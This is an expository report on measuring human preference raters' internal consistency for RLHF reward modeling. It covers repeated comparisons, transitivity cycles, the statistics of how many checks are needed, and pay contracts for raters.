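# Weighting human preference raters by the internal consistency of their judgments

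## What preference raters do and what it means for one to be consistent

A preference rater reads two answers that an AI language model has written to the same request and records which one is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Companies that build chatbots rely on raters because a good answer is easier to recognize than to define. Developers now train on millions of these labels, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

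Raters sometimes contradict themselves. A rater who compares the same two answers again a week later may pick the other one. Whether it is wise to give more weight to consistent raters depends on why people contradict themselves and on what the labels are for.

### From the rater's screen to the model

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people like chatbots to use personal information, has a fairly typical setup. Each participant saw a request with two answers side by side, A and B, and chose among five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues describe, a preference label has four entries: the request, the two answers, and a 0 or a 1 for the choice, so "slightly better" and "much better" are recorded the same way.

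Most developers then train a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden strength and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, treats the choices that people make as a noisy reflection of those strengths. If the answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

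$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, the chance that a rater prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent, and equal scores give 50 percent.

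To train the reward model, the developer starts from the labels and adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For each pair, training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out this loss. In the example, the loss is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. The gradient on the score gap has size 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B, so a label that contradicts the current scores moves them nearly three times as hard as one that confirms them, and a careless label can have a real effect. Once the reward model is ready, the developer has the language model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and trains the language model to write more of the kind that score well.

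Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The derivation in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) starts from Bradley–Terry and swaps the score gap for something one can compute from the language model: how strongly it favors the chosen answer over the rejected one, compared with how strongly a fixed reference model does. The loss for one pair is

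$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\delta_{\text{new}} - \delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(x)$ is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the same curve as before. So DPO makes the same assumption about how raters choose and is vulnerable in the same way to raters who choose badly.

The 73 percent in the formula could be a share of people or a share of occasions. Liu and colleagues read it as a share of people, so that 73 out of a hundred raters choose A. It could equally mean that each rater chooses A 73 times in a hundred. A reward model trained on one label per pair would learn much the same scores either way. But under the first reading, every rater always repeats her own choice and two raters picked at random agree 61 percent of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), whereas under the second, a rater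 agrees even with herself only 61 percent of the time. Telling which reading is right requires asking the same rater more than once.

### Consistency with oneself and agreement with others

Internal consistency is how well one rater's judgments fit with that same rater's other judgments. It comes in three kinds.

Repeat-agreement is the share of repeated comparisons on which a rater makes the same choice again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, call it intra-annotator agreement and want researchers to report it alongside the usual measure of agreement between raters. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a count in which only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research measured it.

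Transitivity can be checked without showing a rater the same pair twice. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If she picks C over A instead, her judgments form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, and no three scores can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Training therefore treats the cycle as noise, whatever the rater meant by it.

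Coherence is how well a rater's answers to different but related questions fit together. A rater would be incoherent, for example, if they marked a chatbot down for refusing to explain how a lock works but rewarded the refusal when the same request was reworded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose coherence tests in *Position*, some with reworded requests and others with separate questions that involve the same value. Coherence tests are the hardest to design, because the designer has to decide which questions are similar enough that the answers should match.

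A rater's internal consistency is different from their agreement with other raters, but the word "consistency" is used for both. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) reports a "consistency rate" of 60 to 75 percent for human preference labels, meaning how often two raters agree, and infers that at least 25 percent of the data is noise. This doesn't follow, because two people with settled and opposite tastes would disagree every time without either one's labels being noise.

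Suppose five raters judge a hundred pairs, each with a short answer and a long, friendly one. Four of them always choose the long answer. The fifth always chooses the short one because she finds the padding a waste of time. She makes the same choice when a pair is repeated, ranks three answers of different lengths without a cycle, and still prefers short answers when the topic changes. Her repeat-agreement is 100 percent, and her agreement with the majority is zero. A rater who flipped a coin would score about 50 percent on both. A manager who ranks raters by their agreement with others would therefore place the coin-flipper above her.

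A rater can be highly consistent and still give wrong labels. Harvey and colleagues borrow a distinction from measurement theory between reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats, and validity, which is whether it is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may be perfectly consistent, but at most one of them is answering the question the developer had in mind. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer also looks perfectly consistent unless the same pair is shown again with the sides swapped.

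### Why a rater contradicts herself

The least interesting cause of inconsistency is inattention. A tired or hurried rater picks without reading, which Liu and colleagues model as choosing each answer with probability one half, whatever it contains. Ghafouri and colleagues found a likely case in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. One rater gave a 1 on one occasion and a 47 on another to a chatbot answer that merely repeated the user's request word for word. The 1 is fair, but the 47 suggests that she had not read the answer. Managers have trouble catching such lapses from single labels because tastes differ and an odd choice may be sincere, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out.

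Raters also waver on close calls, where they see the two answers as nearly equal. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this. At a score gap of 0.2, the better answer wins 55 percent of the time, so a rater who always follows the formula would repeat her choice on 50.5 percent of such pairs. No realistic number of repeats would distinguish her from the coin flipper. Real raters show the same tendency. In a small retest with ten people, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that "slightly better" choices held up 58.6 percent of the time and "much better" choices 73.9 percent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from a very large set of preference pairs, reports that even trained raters kept running into pairs they could not confidently decide.

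People can still choose consistently between two options they value equally. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes an experiment in which people first adjusted pairs of options until both were worth the same to them, then chose between the two in a later session. They tended to choose the option that was better on the more important dimension, such as a baseball player's batting average rather than his home runs.

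Slovic's larger claim is that people often have no preference until somebody asks, and then build one. He and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Players could also lose chips on either bet. About half the players chose each bet, but when the researchers asked for selling prices, 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because economists tried to eliminate the effect, with better incentives among other things, and mostly failed. People pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing. Preferences built this way can also be short-lived. In experiments by Simon (2008) and co-authors, people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but the shifts had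 faded within a week, and in one experiment within fifteen minutes.

The extreme case is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 reported on Americans' answers to the same policy questions over several years. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, compared with the ten expected from coin flips. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered more or less at random. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* uses the same surveys but rejects the thesis that only 20 to 30 percent of the public have true attitudes, partly because a person's answers can vary over time even when they do have an attitude.

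Ghafouri and colleagues think much preference data has Converse's problem. One rater in PRISM scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They collected 44 cases in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. It would be a mistake to rely on this split, because they sorted the cases largely by how much each exchange gave the rater to have an opinion about. That makes a greeting a non-attitude almost by definition, although the rater who gave it 10, 50 and 100 may just have been bored.

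A rater may also be inconsistent because her values conflict, and in that case she may care a good deal about the choice. Quan notes that one answer is often better in one respect and worse in another, with helpfulness against harmlessness as the standard example. Suppose somebody asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take, and one answer gives the figures while the other holds back and recommends a pharmacist. A rater who values both usefulness and caution, but has no fixed way of weighing them, may choose differently on different days. Her wavering is informative. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that if she chooses one answer in 75 percent of contexts, she has a weak preference that can be measured, and that training on it can be defensible.

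Of the possible causes of inconsistency, only inattention is plainly bad work. A low consistency score alone does not identify the cause, but the remedy depends on it. A bored rater needs a break or a replacement, a confusing question needs a rewrite, and an honest close call needs no remedy. Harvey and colleagues describe how some managers treated all labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay large numbers of raters, when the instructions or the material were more likely at fault.

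### What would make one label better than another

The quality of a label depends on what one checks it against, and there are at least four candidates.

Some requests, such as a sum or a piece of code, have a checkable answer. The better answer is the one that works, and label quality is the share of labels that pick it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that people without AI tools were worse at picking it than people with them. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, points out that assuming a single truth makes sense for whether an image contains a bird, but much less sense for whether a comment is toxic.

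Where no such check exists, one can ask whether the label matches the rater's own considered view. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this view as the rater's "primary label", the one she would give most often if she judged the same item repeatedly. A slip is then a label that differs from her own primary label, regardless of what other raters think. This sense of quality is the closest to repeat-agreement, and the dissenting rater scores perfectly on it.

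More commonly, raters are judged against the majority. Project managers collect several labels per item and treat the most frequent one as the truth. Gordon and colleagues calculated how much disagreement this hides in a well-known task of spotting toxic comments. A hypothetical classifier that matched every majority label scored only 0.73 against the individual raters' primary labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Majority labels can also be less consistent than the raters who produce them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of two sentences that contain the same contested phrase but go to different groups of raters. If one group finds the phrase offensive and the other does not, the majority labels conflict even though every rater may have been consistent.

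Finally, developers pay for labels to improve the model they train on them, but that model's performance is almost useless for judging one rater. Liu and colleagues call it an aggregate, delayed and noisy proxy for any single rater's effort, because training mixes labels from many raters and evaluation spans dozens of measures.

This report assesses a proposal that developers measure each rater's internal consistency and give consistent raters more weight when training a model. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a version in which developers exclude or downweight responses that look like non-attitudes and give suitable weights to those that are partly consistent. Liu and colleagues want companies to monitor raters by self-consistency, because comparing raters with an expert works badly when they may legitimately disagree with the expert. Unlike majority voting, consistency weighting preserves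 the influence of a dissenting rater with steady views. But it would reduce the influence of a rater who happens to get many close calls or who takes both sides of a hard question seriously. Ghafouri and colleagues are confident that non-attitudes are a problem, but they leave open whether weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

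## Measuring repeat-agreement by asking the same comparison twice

To weight raters by consistency, a developer needs a consistency score for each rater. The simplest way to get one is to show a rater a pair of answers she has already judged and see whether she picks the same answer again. This requires no expert or second rater, and it doesn't penalize a rater for holding settled views that differ from other raters' views. But a score based on only a few repeats depends mostly on chance, and even an exact score reflects both carelessness and honest indecision without separating them.

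### Setting up the repeats

In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the company picks some of a rater's pairs at random and puts each one in her queue twice. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. The repeats should appear in a different session if possible, and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, so repeating 5 percent of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. For datasets that many other people will use, they recommend repeating 20 to 30 percent of the items after one or two weeks.

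The gap should be long enough for the rater to forget her choice and short enough that her taste is unlikely to have changed. A rater who remembers picking A can pick it again without reading anything, which inflates her score. Twenty comparisons may take less than an hour, and people can easily remember a striking answer for that long. After several months, a different choice may reflect a real change of taste. A gap of about a week seems a sensible compromise. It would also outlast the temporary shifts in preference that Simon and co-authors found.

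The rater should not see her first choice or know which pairs are repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. The researchers had stored the chatbot's answers, which is essential because the chatbot would probably write different ones the second time.

The designer should also swap the sides of some repeated pairs. Suppose a careless rater picks the left-hand answer 80 percent of the time, whatever it contains. She will pick the same answer both times on 68 percent of repeats if the sides stay the same (0.8² + 0.2²), but on only 32 percent if they are swapped. Swapping half of the pairs is better than swapping all of them, because the difference between the two agreement rates then shows how much she favors one side.

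Choosing the repeated pairs at random makes the score representative of the rater's ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues would also balance the draw by type of content if it varies a lot. If raters share material, repeating the same pairs for all of them is even better, since some pairs are much harder to judge consistently than others.

### What the score measures

Liu and colleagues use a simple model of a rater. She judges a share $\eta$ of the items with care and guesses on the rest. When she guesses, her two labels match half the time. When she is careful, they match with probability $1-\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the instability of a careful rater. If $\delta$ is 0 she always repeats her choice, and if it is 1 she might as well flip a coin. The overall chance that her labels match is

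$$P(\text{same choice}) = \eta\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right) + (1-\eta)\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.1, a rater who is careful on 95 percent of items gives the same answer twice 92.75 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent does so 86 percent of the time.

Repeat-agreement cannot separate $\eta$ from $\delta$, because they appear only as the product $\eta(1-\delta)$. If a rater's repeat-agreement is 86 percent, the product is 0.72. She could be careful on 80 percent of items with $\delta$ = 0.1, or careful on every item with $\delta$ = 0.28. Asking her more repeats would measure the product more exactly but would not distinguish these two cases. Liu and colleagues instead assume a value for $\delta$, using 0.02 in their main simulations. They argue that it should be small but do not measure it.

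A developer could try to separate $\eta$ from $\delta$ by using pairs in which one answer is plainly better. A careful rater should hardly waver on those, so her repeat-agreement on them depends almost entirely on $\eta$. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using a similar set of clear cases to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate. If a rater repeats her choice on 95 percent of the clear pairs, $\eta$ is 0.9. If she repeats it on only 77 percent of ordinary pairs, $\eta(1-\delta)$ is 0.54, so $\delta$ is 0.4. This works only if she takes the same care over both kinds of pair, and she may well take less over the hard ones because they need more reading.

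The formula also assumes that care depends on the item, so a rater who reads a pair properly the first time also does so the second time. If her lapses on the two occasions are independent, she labels the pair carefully both times only $\eta^2$ of the time, and $\eta^2$ should replace $\eta$. The rater with $\eta$ = 0.8 and $\delta$ = 0.1 would then repeat herself 79 percent of the time instead of 86 percent.

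The more serious assumption is that a careless rater chooses at random, because real people take shortcuts. A rater who always chooses the longer answer without reading either one gets a perfect repeat-agreement score, even when the sides are swapped, so the model would classify her as careful on every item.

### How many repeats a reliable score takes

If a rater's true repeat-agreement rate is $A$, the standard error of her score after $n$ repeats is $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. For a true rate of 90 percent and 20 repeats, that is 6.7 percentage points. A rater who gives the same answer on 18 of 20 repeats could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 70 to 97 percent.

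Liu and colleagues give the example of a company that wants raters to be careful on 95 percent of items and penalizes those who are careful on 80 percent or less. Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.1 and that the company accepts a 5 percent risk of error each way. It has to distinguish a repeat-agreement of 92.75 percent from one of 86 percent. The number of repeats it needs is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{0.9275 \times 0.0725} + \sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14}\right)}{0.9275 - 0.86}\right)^2 \approx 220$$

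where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 percent in one tail of a bell curve. The company would pass a rater who matched on at least 198 of the 220.

With 20 repeats, the better rater matches on 18.6 pairs on average and the worse one on 17.2. If the company requires at least 18 matches, it fails 17 percent of the better raters and passes nearly half of the worse ones. Requiring 19 would pass fewer of the worse raters but fail more of the better ones.

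Twenty repeats are enough to catch somebody who guesses on everything. A coin flipper would match on 15 or more only 2 percent of the time, while either of the other two raters nearly always would. The routine protocol of Ghafouri and colleagues mainly targets severe cases like this. But they also say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate an individual's consistency reliably, which is too optimistic. This matters for weighting because most raters are not coin flippers, and their weights depend on smaller differences between them. If true rates averaged 90 percent and varied between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points, nearly two thirds of the variance in scores from 20 repeats would come from chance.

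Their percentages are more useful than their minimum. Five percent of 2,000 items is 100 repeats, which lowers the standard error to 3 points if the true agreement rate is 90 percent. At 5 percent, a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week would take a little over four weeks to reach 220 repeats. The company would have to wait that long for her score and assume that she was equally careful throughout.

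### Repeats compared with expert checks

The usual alternative is for an expert to label some of the rater's pairs and compare. Liu and colleagues worked out the smallest number of checks an expert would need to tell careful raters from careless ones, even if the expert knew exactly how likely people were to prefer each answer. The number was between 100 and 500 on three of the four preference datasets. It was much lower on the fourth, Skywork, because most of its pairs have a clear winner. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts might have to check a few hundred every week. They point out that the company could then hire the experts to do the labeling instead, but would have to check the experts' work too.

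The figure of 220 repeats is not quite comparable with the 100 to 500 expert checks, because the expert figures are a theoretical minimum and mostly concern a different task, distinguishing a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80 or 90 percent of the time. That task would take about 107 repeats for the 80 percent rater and about 350 for the 90 percent one, by the calculation above. A repeat is cheaper, though, because it requires only one more ordinary label, while a check takes an expert's time.

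Repeats seem to have a much clearer advantage over the kind of check that companies actually use, which just counts how often rater and expert agree. The chance of agreement is then $1/2 + \bar{c}\eta/2$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of

$$4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a careful rater picks A, and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. This is the earlier formula with $\bar{c}$ in place of $1-\delta$, so repeats are more informative whenever $1-\delta$ is larger than $\bar{c}$. If $p$ and $p_e$ are both 0.73, $\bar{c}$ is 0.21, compared with 0.9 for repeats when $\delta$ = 0.1. Separating the 95 percent rater from the 80 percent one would then take about 10,000 expert checks. Whether repeats are the better choice depends on what the 0.73 means.

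### Close calls

Suppose a rater reads every pair carefully but is torn over one of them. Each time she sees it, she picks A with probability 0.7, independently of what she did before. The chance that her two choices match is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. In the formula of Liu and colleagues, that corresponds to a $\delta$ of 0.84, even though she has done nothing wrong. More generally, a careful rater who picks A with probability $p$ on each occasion has

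$$1-\delta = (2p-1)^2 = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side equals $\bar{c}$ for an expert with the same $p$. So if raters waver in this way, repeating a pair is no more informative than having it checked by an expert who shares the rater's tastes. With $p$ = 0.73, the company would again need about 10,000 repeats.

The statistical advantage of repeats therefore depends on treating $p$ as a share of people, each of whom has a nearly fixed choice. A pair can then split the public evenly and still be easy for every individual, as it is for a rater who always prefers the short answer. But Liu and colleagues also assume that a careful rater is equally unstable on every pair, which is false if even some pairs are close calls for her.

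The formula still works if $\delta$ is read as an average over a rater's pairs, provided she is equally careful with all of them. But that average depends on which pairs she gets. Suppose two raters read everything carefully, always repeat their answers on clear pairs, and repeat them 58 percent of the time on close calls. If close calls make up 20 percent of the first rater's pairs and 60 percent of the second's, their repeat-agreement rates will be 92 and 75 percent. A company that assumed $\delta$ = 0.1 would conclude that the second rater was guessing on 45 percent of her items.

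Repeating the same pairs for all raters removes the part of this difference that comes from the material, but not the part that comes from the raters' tastes. A rater who cares equally about brevity and detail will find many pairs hard that are easy for someone who cares only about brevity, so her repeat-agreement score will be lower.

### What repeat rates researchers have found

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct measurement. Its ten returning participants picked the same answer in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons, or 68 percent. The margin of error is about ten points either way, and somewhat larger once we account for only ten people supplying all 75 comparisons. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that option counted as a mismatch. About 18 percent of the judgments in the full dataset were ties, so a person who chose ties at that rate but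 otherwise answered at random would have matched about 41 percent of the time, rather than 50.

If we ignore this complication, 68 percent agreement means that $\eta(1-\delta)$ is 0.36. With $\delta$ = 0.1, the participants would have been guessing on 60 percent of the pairs, which is hard to believe because they were comparing answers to their own questions. If they were careful throughout, $\delta$ would be 0.64. People who always read both answers but pick their favorite only 80 percent of the time would also agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Wavering seems more likely than guessing to explain most of the mismatches.

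Participants repeated their "slightly better" choices less often than their "much better" ones, which suggests the same thing, since $\delta$ should be higher for close calls. But with only 29 "slightly better" choices and 46 "much better" ones, the 15-point difference has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had a preference.

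Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in PRISM instead of running their own retest. They began with 136 cases in which one rater had made nearly the same request twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. In 71 of these, the requests or the answers were not identical, so the rater may have preferred one answer to the other. Removing them left 65 cases, and requiring the same chatbot to have written both answers left 44. The scores in these 44 cases differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

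The researchers analyzed only the repeats on which raters had been inconsistent, so these cases do not give a repeat rate. Apart from the non-attitudes and the preferences formed on the spot, they found 4 cases of misreading or confusion about the task and 1 real view that had not yet settled. The count of misreadings is probably too low, because the researchers could recognize one only when a rater gave a decent score to an obviously broken answer, such as a chatbot repeating the user's words. A careless score for a good greeting would look like a non-attitude.

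Some of the inconsistencies may also have come from earlier turns in the conversation. One rater gave 90 and 59 to the same reply, in which a chatbot agreed to change the subject from slavery, and the quality of that reply depends on how the discussion had gone. A chatbot's "You're welcome" after investment advice received 100 and 50, and a rater might reasonably score it lower if the advice was poor. The researchers matched the request, the answer and the chatbot, but not the earlier turns, and they acknowledge elsewhere that PRISM's scores reflect whole conversations. Context explains other cases poorly. A greeting usually opens a conversation, so probably nothing came before it to justify scores of 10, 50 and 100. One rater also gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether one may bury a geocache, a box that hobbyists hide for others to find.

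People can be much more consistent on other kinds of judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight raters to score the similarity of two chatbot answers from 1 to 5, then showed them some pairs again later with the order of the answers reversed. Out of 24 repeats, raters gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No score moved by more than one point, whereas two different raters were within a point of each other on overall similarity only 78 percent of the time. These raters agreed with themselves more than with each other, as Liu and colleagues expect. However, similarity may be easier to judge than preference, because raters don't have to decide which qualities matter most to them.

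Measuring both self-agreement and agreement between raters helps distinguish a rater's inconsistency from real differences between raters. This is one reason Abercrombie and colleagues want researchers to report self-agreement.

A rater's consistency can differ between two parts of the same task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the attempts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match), was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the low agreement. One expert cannot show what is typical, but the result suggests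 that a low score can reflect the question as much as the rater.

For a choice between two answers, where chance agreement is 50 percent, kappa equals $\eta(1-\delta)$. The 0.36 from the memory study is therefore roughly on the same scale, and closer to the expert's figure for labels than to the one for boundaries.

### Paying raters to repeat themselves

Liu and colleagues also propose that companies use repeats to set pay, and they compare two kinds of contract. A bonus contract pays a base wage plus a fixed sum if the rater matches her first choice on enough pairs. A linear contract pays more for every match. Under either contract, a careful rater can lose money through bad luck. In their model, raters dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept it.

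The researchers measure how far the company falls short of an ideal in which it can observe effort directly. With $n$ repeats, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under a bonus contract and $1/n$ under a linear one, and they prove that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate. Going from 20 repeats to 220 would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 4.5 with a bonus and 11 with linear pay. The bonus does worse because it rewards extra care only near the cutoff, so a rater comfortably above it gains almost nothing from being more careful. Earlier work by Frick and co-authors had favored bonuses, but it assumed that people choose between a few fixed levels of effort.

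The number of repeats a company would need depends heavily on $\delta$. The simulations use values from 0 to 0.20. If the participants in the memory study were careful throughout, their $\delta$ was about 0.64. According to Liu and colleagues' formula, a company with such raters would need about 45 times as many repeats to reach the same shortfall under linear pay as one whose raters had a $\delta$ of 0.02.

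Paying for repeat-agreement also gives raters a reason to be consistent without being careful. They can earn the full bonus by always choosing the longer answer, which is quick, or by keeping notes of their choices. In the model, raters can do neither and can save effort only by guessing. A company that pays for matches would need another way to check that raters are reading the answers, such as including pairs in which the longer answer is plainly wrong.

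## Measuring transitivity by looking for cycles

A developer can also test a rater's consistency without repeating any comparison. If a rater compares three answers in pairs, her three choices either rank the answers or form a cycle. All three labels are new, so they can all be used for training. But the test misses most mistakes, because they do not produce a cycle, and some of the cycles it finds are not mistakes.

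### Counting cycles

The standard count comes from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*. It requires a rater to judge every pair in a set of answers to one request, with no ties. Take any three of the answers, which I'll call a triple. If the triple has no cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two. If it has a cycle, no answer does. An answer with $s$ wins beats both others in $s(s-1)/2$ triples, so one can find the number of cycles among $n$ answers from the win totals alone:

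$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i-1)}{2}$$

The first term is the total number of triples. The coefficient of consistence then compares $T$ with the largest number of cycles possible:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is $(n^3-n)/24$ if $n$ is odd and $(n^3-4n)/24$ if it is even. A rater with no cycles scores 1, and a rater with as many as possible scores 0.

Suppose a rater compares five answers. A beats B, C and D but loses to E. B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. B, C and D all beat E. The answers have 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 wins, and there are 10 triples, so the number of cycles is 10 − (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 4. The maximum for five answers is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

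Three of the four cycles involve E's surprising win over A. If the rater pressed the wrong button on that pair, correcting it would leave one cycle and raise the coefficient to 0.8. Chance also has a large effect on such small sets. A rater who flips a coin forms a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so she averages 2.5 cycles and a coefficient of 0.5. But she gets four or five cycles 30 percent of the time and none 12 percent of the time.

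The coefficient also means different things for sets of different sizes. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, rewrite it by multiplying the share of triples that are cycles by a factor and subtracting the result from 1. The factor rises from 1 for three answers towards 4 for very large sets. A rater who flips a coin for each judgment therefore averages 0.75 with three answers, 0.5 with five and 0.09 with thirty. The share of triples that form cycles is a safer measure for comparing raters who judged sets of different sizes.

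### Why most mistakes leave no cycle

Suppose a rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, but makes one mistake when comparing them in pairs. If she wrongly picks B over A, her choices are still transitive and give the order B, A, C. They are also transitive if she wrongly picks C over B, which gives A, C, B. She creates a cycle only if she picks C over A, which is her least likely mistake because those two answers are furthest apart.

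The Bradley–Terry model gives the exact rates. Say a careful rater prefers A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 for each step, so for A against C they are 49 to 9, or 84.5 percent. The chance of a cycle is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.155 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.845 \approx 0.15$$

The two terms correspond to the two directions in which a cycle can run. The careful rater, who faces many close calls, departs from her own ranking at least once in 59 percent of triples but forms a cycle in only 15 percent. A rater who flips a coin without reading anything forms a cycle in 25 percent, only ten percentage points more.

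Separating these two raters, with a 5 percent chance of mistaking either one for the other, takes about 177 separate triples, or 531 comparisons. Larger sets of answers require fewer comparisons, because each comparison belongs to several triples and some of the answers are far apart. With five evenly spaced answers, the careful rater averages 0.93 cycles and the coin flipper averages 2.5, and seven such sets, or 70 comparisons, are enough.

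Finer distinctions take many more comparisons. If the same rater is careful on a share $\eta$ of pairs and guesses on the rest, her cycle rate for three neighboring answers is about $0.25 - 0.098\eta^2$. The rate is 16.2 percent for a rater who is careful on 95 percent of pairs and 18.7 percent for one who is careful on 80 percent. Telling them apart would take about 2,400 separate triples, or roughly 900 comparisons in sets of five.

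The test works far better for raters whose preferences never waver. Their cycle rate is $(1-\eta^2)/4$, which is 2.4 percent at 95 percent care and 9 percent at 80 percent care. Distinguishing those two levels of care takes about 120 separate triples, compared with about 100 repeats. The triples involve more comparisons, but the developer can use them all as ordinary labels. Like repeats, cycles are good for finding carelessness in people with firm preferences but poor for finding it in people with many close calls.

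A rater's coefficient also depends heavily on how far apart the answers are. Pokharel and colleagues simulated a judge who picked the better of two neighboring items only 57 percent of the time. With 30 items, the judge's coefficient was still 0.86, because most of the pairs were far apart and easy. A developer who gives one rater varied answers and another rater near-duplicates would find the first more transitive even if both took equal care. Giving all raters the same sets removes this difference, as it does for repeats.

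### Transitivity as a replacement for repeats

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes measuring a rater's self-consistency by transitivity instead of repeats. His main reasons are that repeats take up the rater's time with pairs she has already judged, and that a long or second session may tire her and make her more careless, so that the repeats partly cause the inconsistency they are meant to measure. He offers no data, but the argument about time is sound.

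His measure applies kappa to the share of transitive triples. If ties are allowed and all three options are equally likely, 13 of the 27 possible outcomes are transitive, so the chance level is 48 percent. If the rater must choose, the chance level is 75 percent. Amidei considers this too high and calls his measure unsuitable for forced choices. That seems too strict, since kappa already corrects for chance. For example, the careful rater above would score 0.39. The high chance level makes the score noisier, but a developer can reduce the noise by using more triples.

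His other reservation, which is more serious for chatbots, is that transitivity is a fair demand only if the rater applies the same criterion throughout. A rater comparing three sentences might prefer the first to the second and the second to the third for their grammar, but the third to the first because it reads more smoothly. Amidei doesn't regard such cycles as strictly a failure of consistency, and he thinks his measure is less suitable for broad criteria such as "overall quality", which is what preference raters usually have to judge.

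Transitivity and repeat-agreement also measure different things. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge who shuffles the items at random and then reports every pair according to the shuffled order. This judge never forms a cycle, but a second run would give an unrelated order. Another judge could report the same cycle every time. Like the first judge, a human rater might care about brevity on Monday and warmth on Thursday. Her choices may be transitive within each session, and only repeating comparisons across sessions would show the change.

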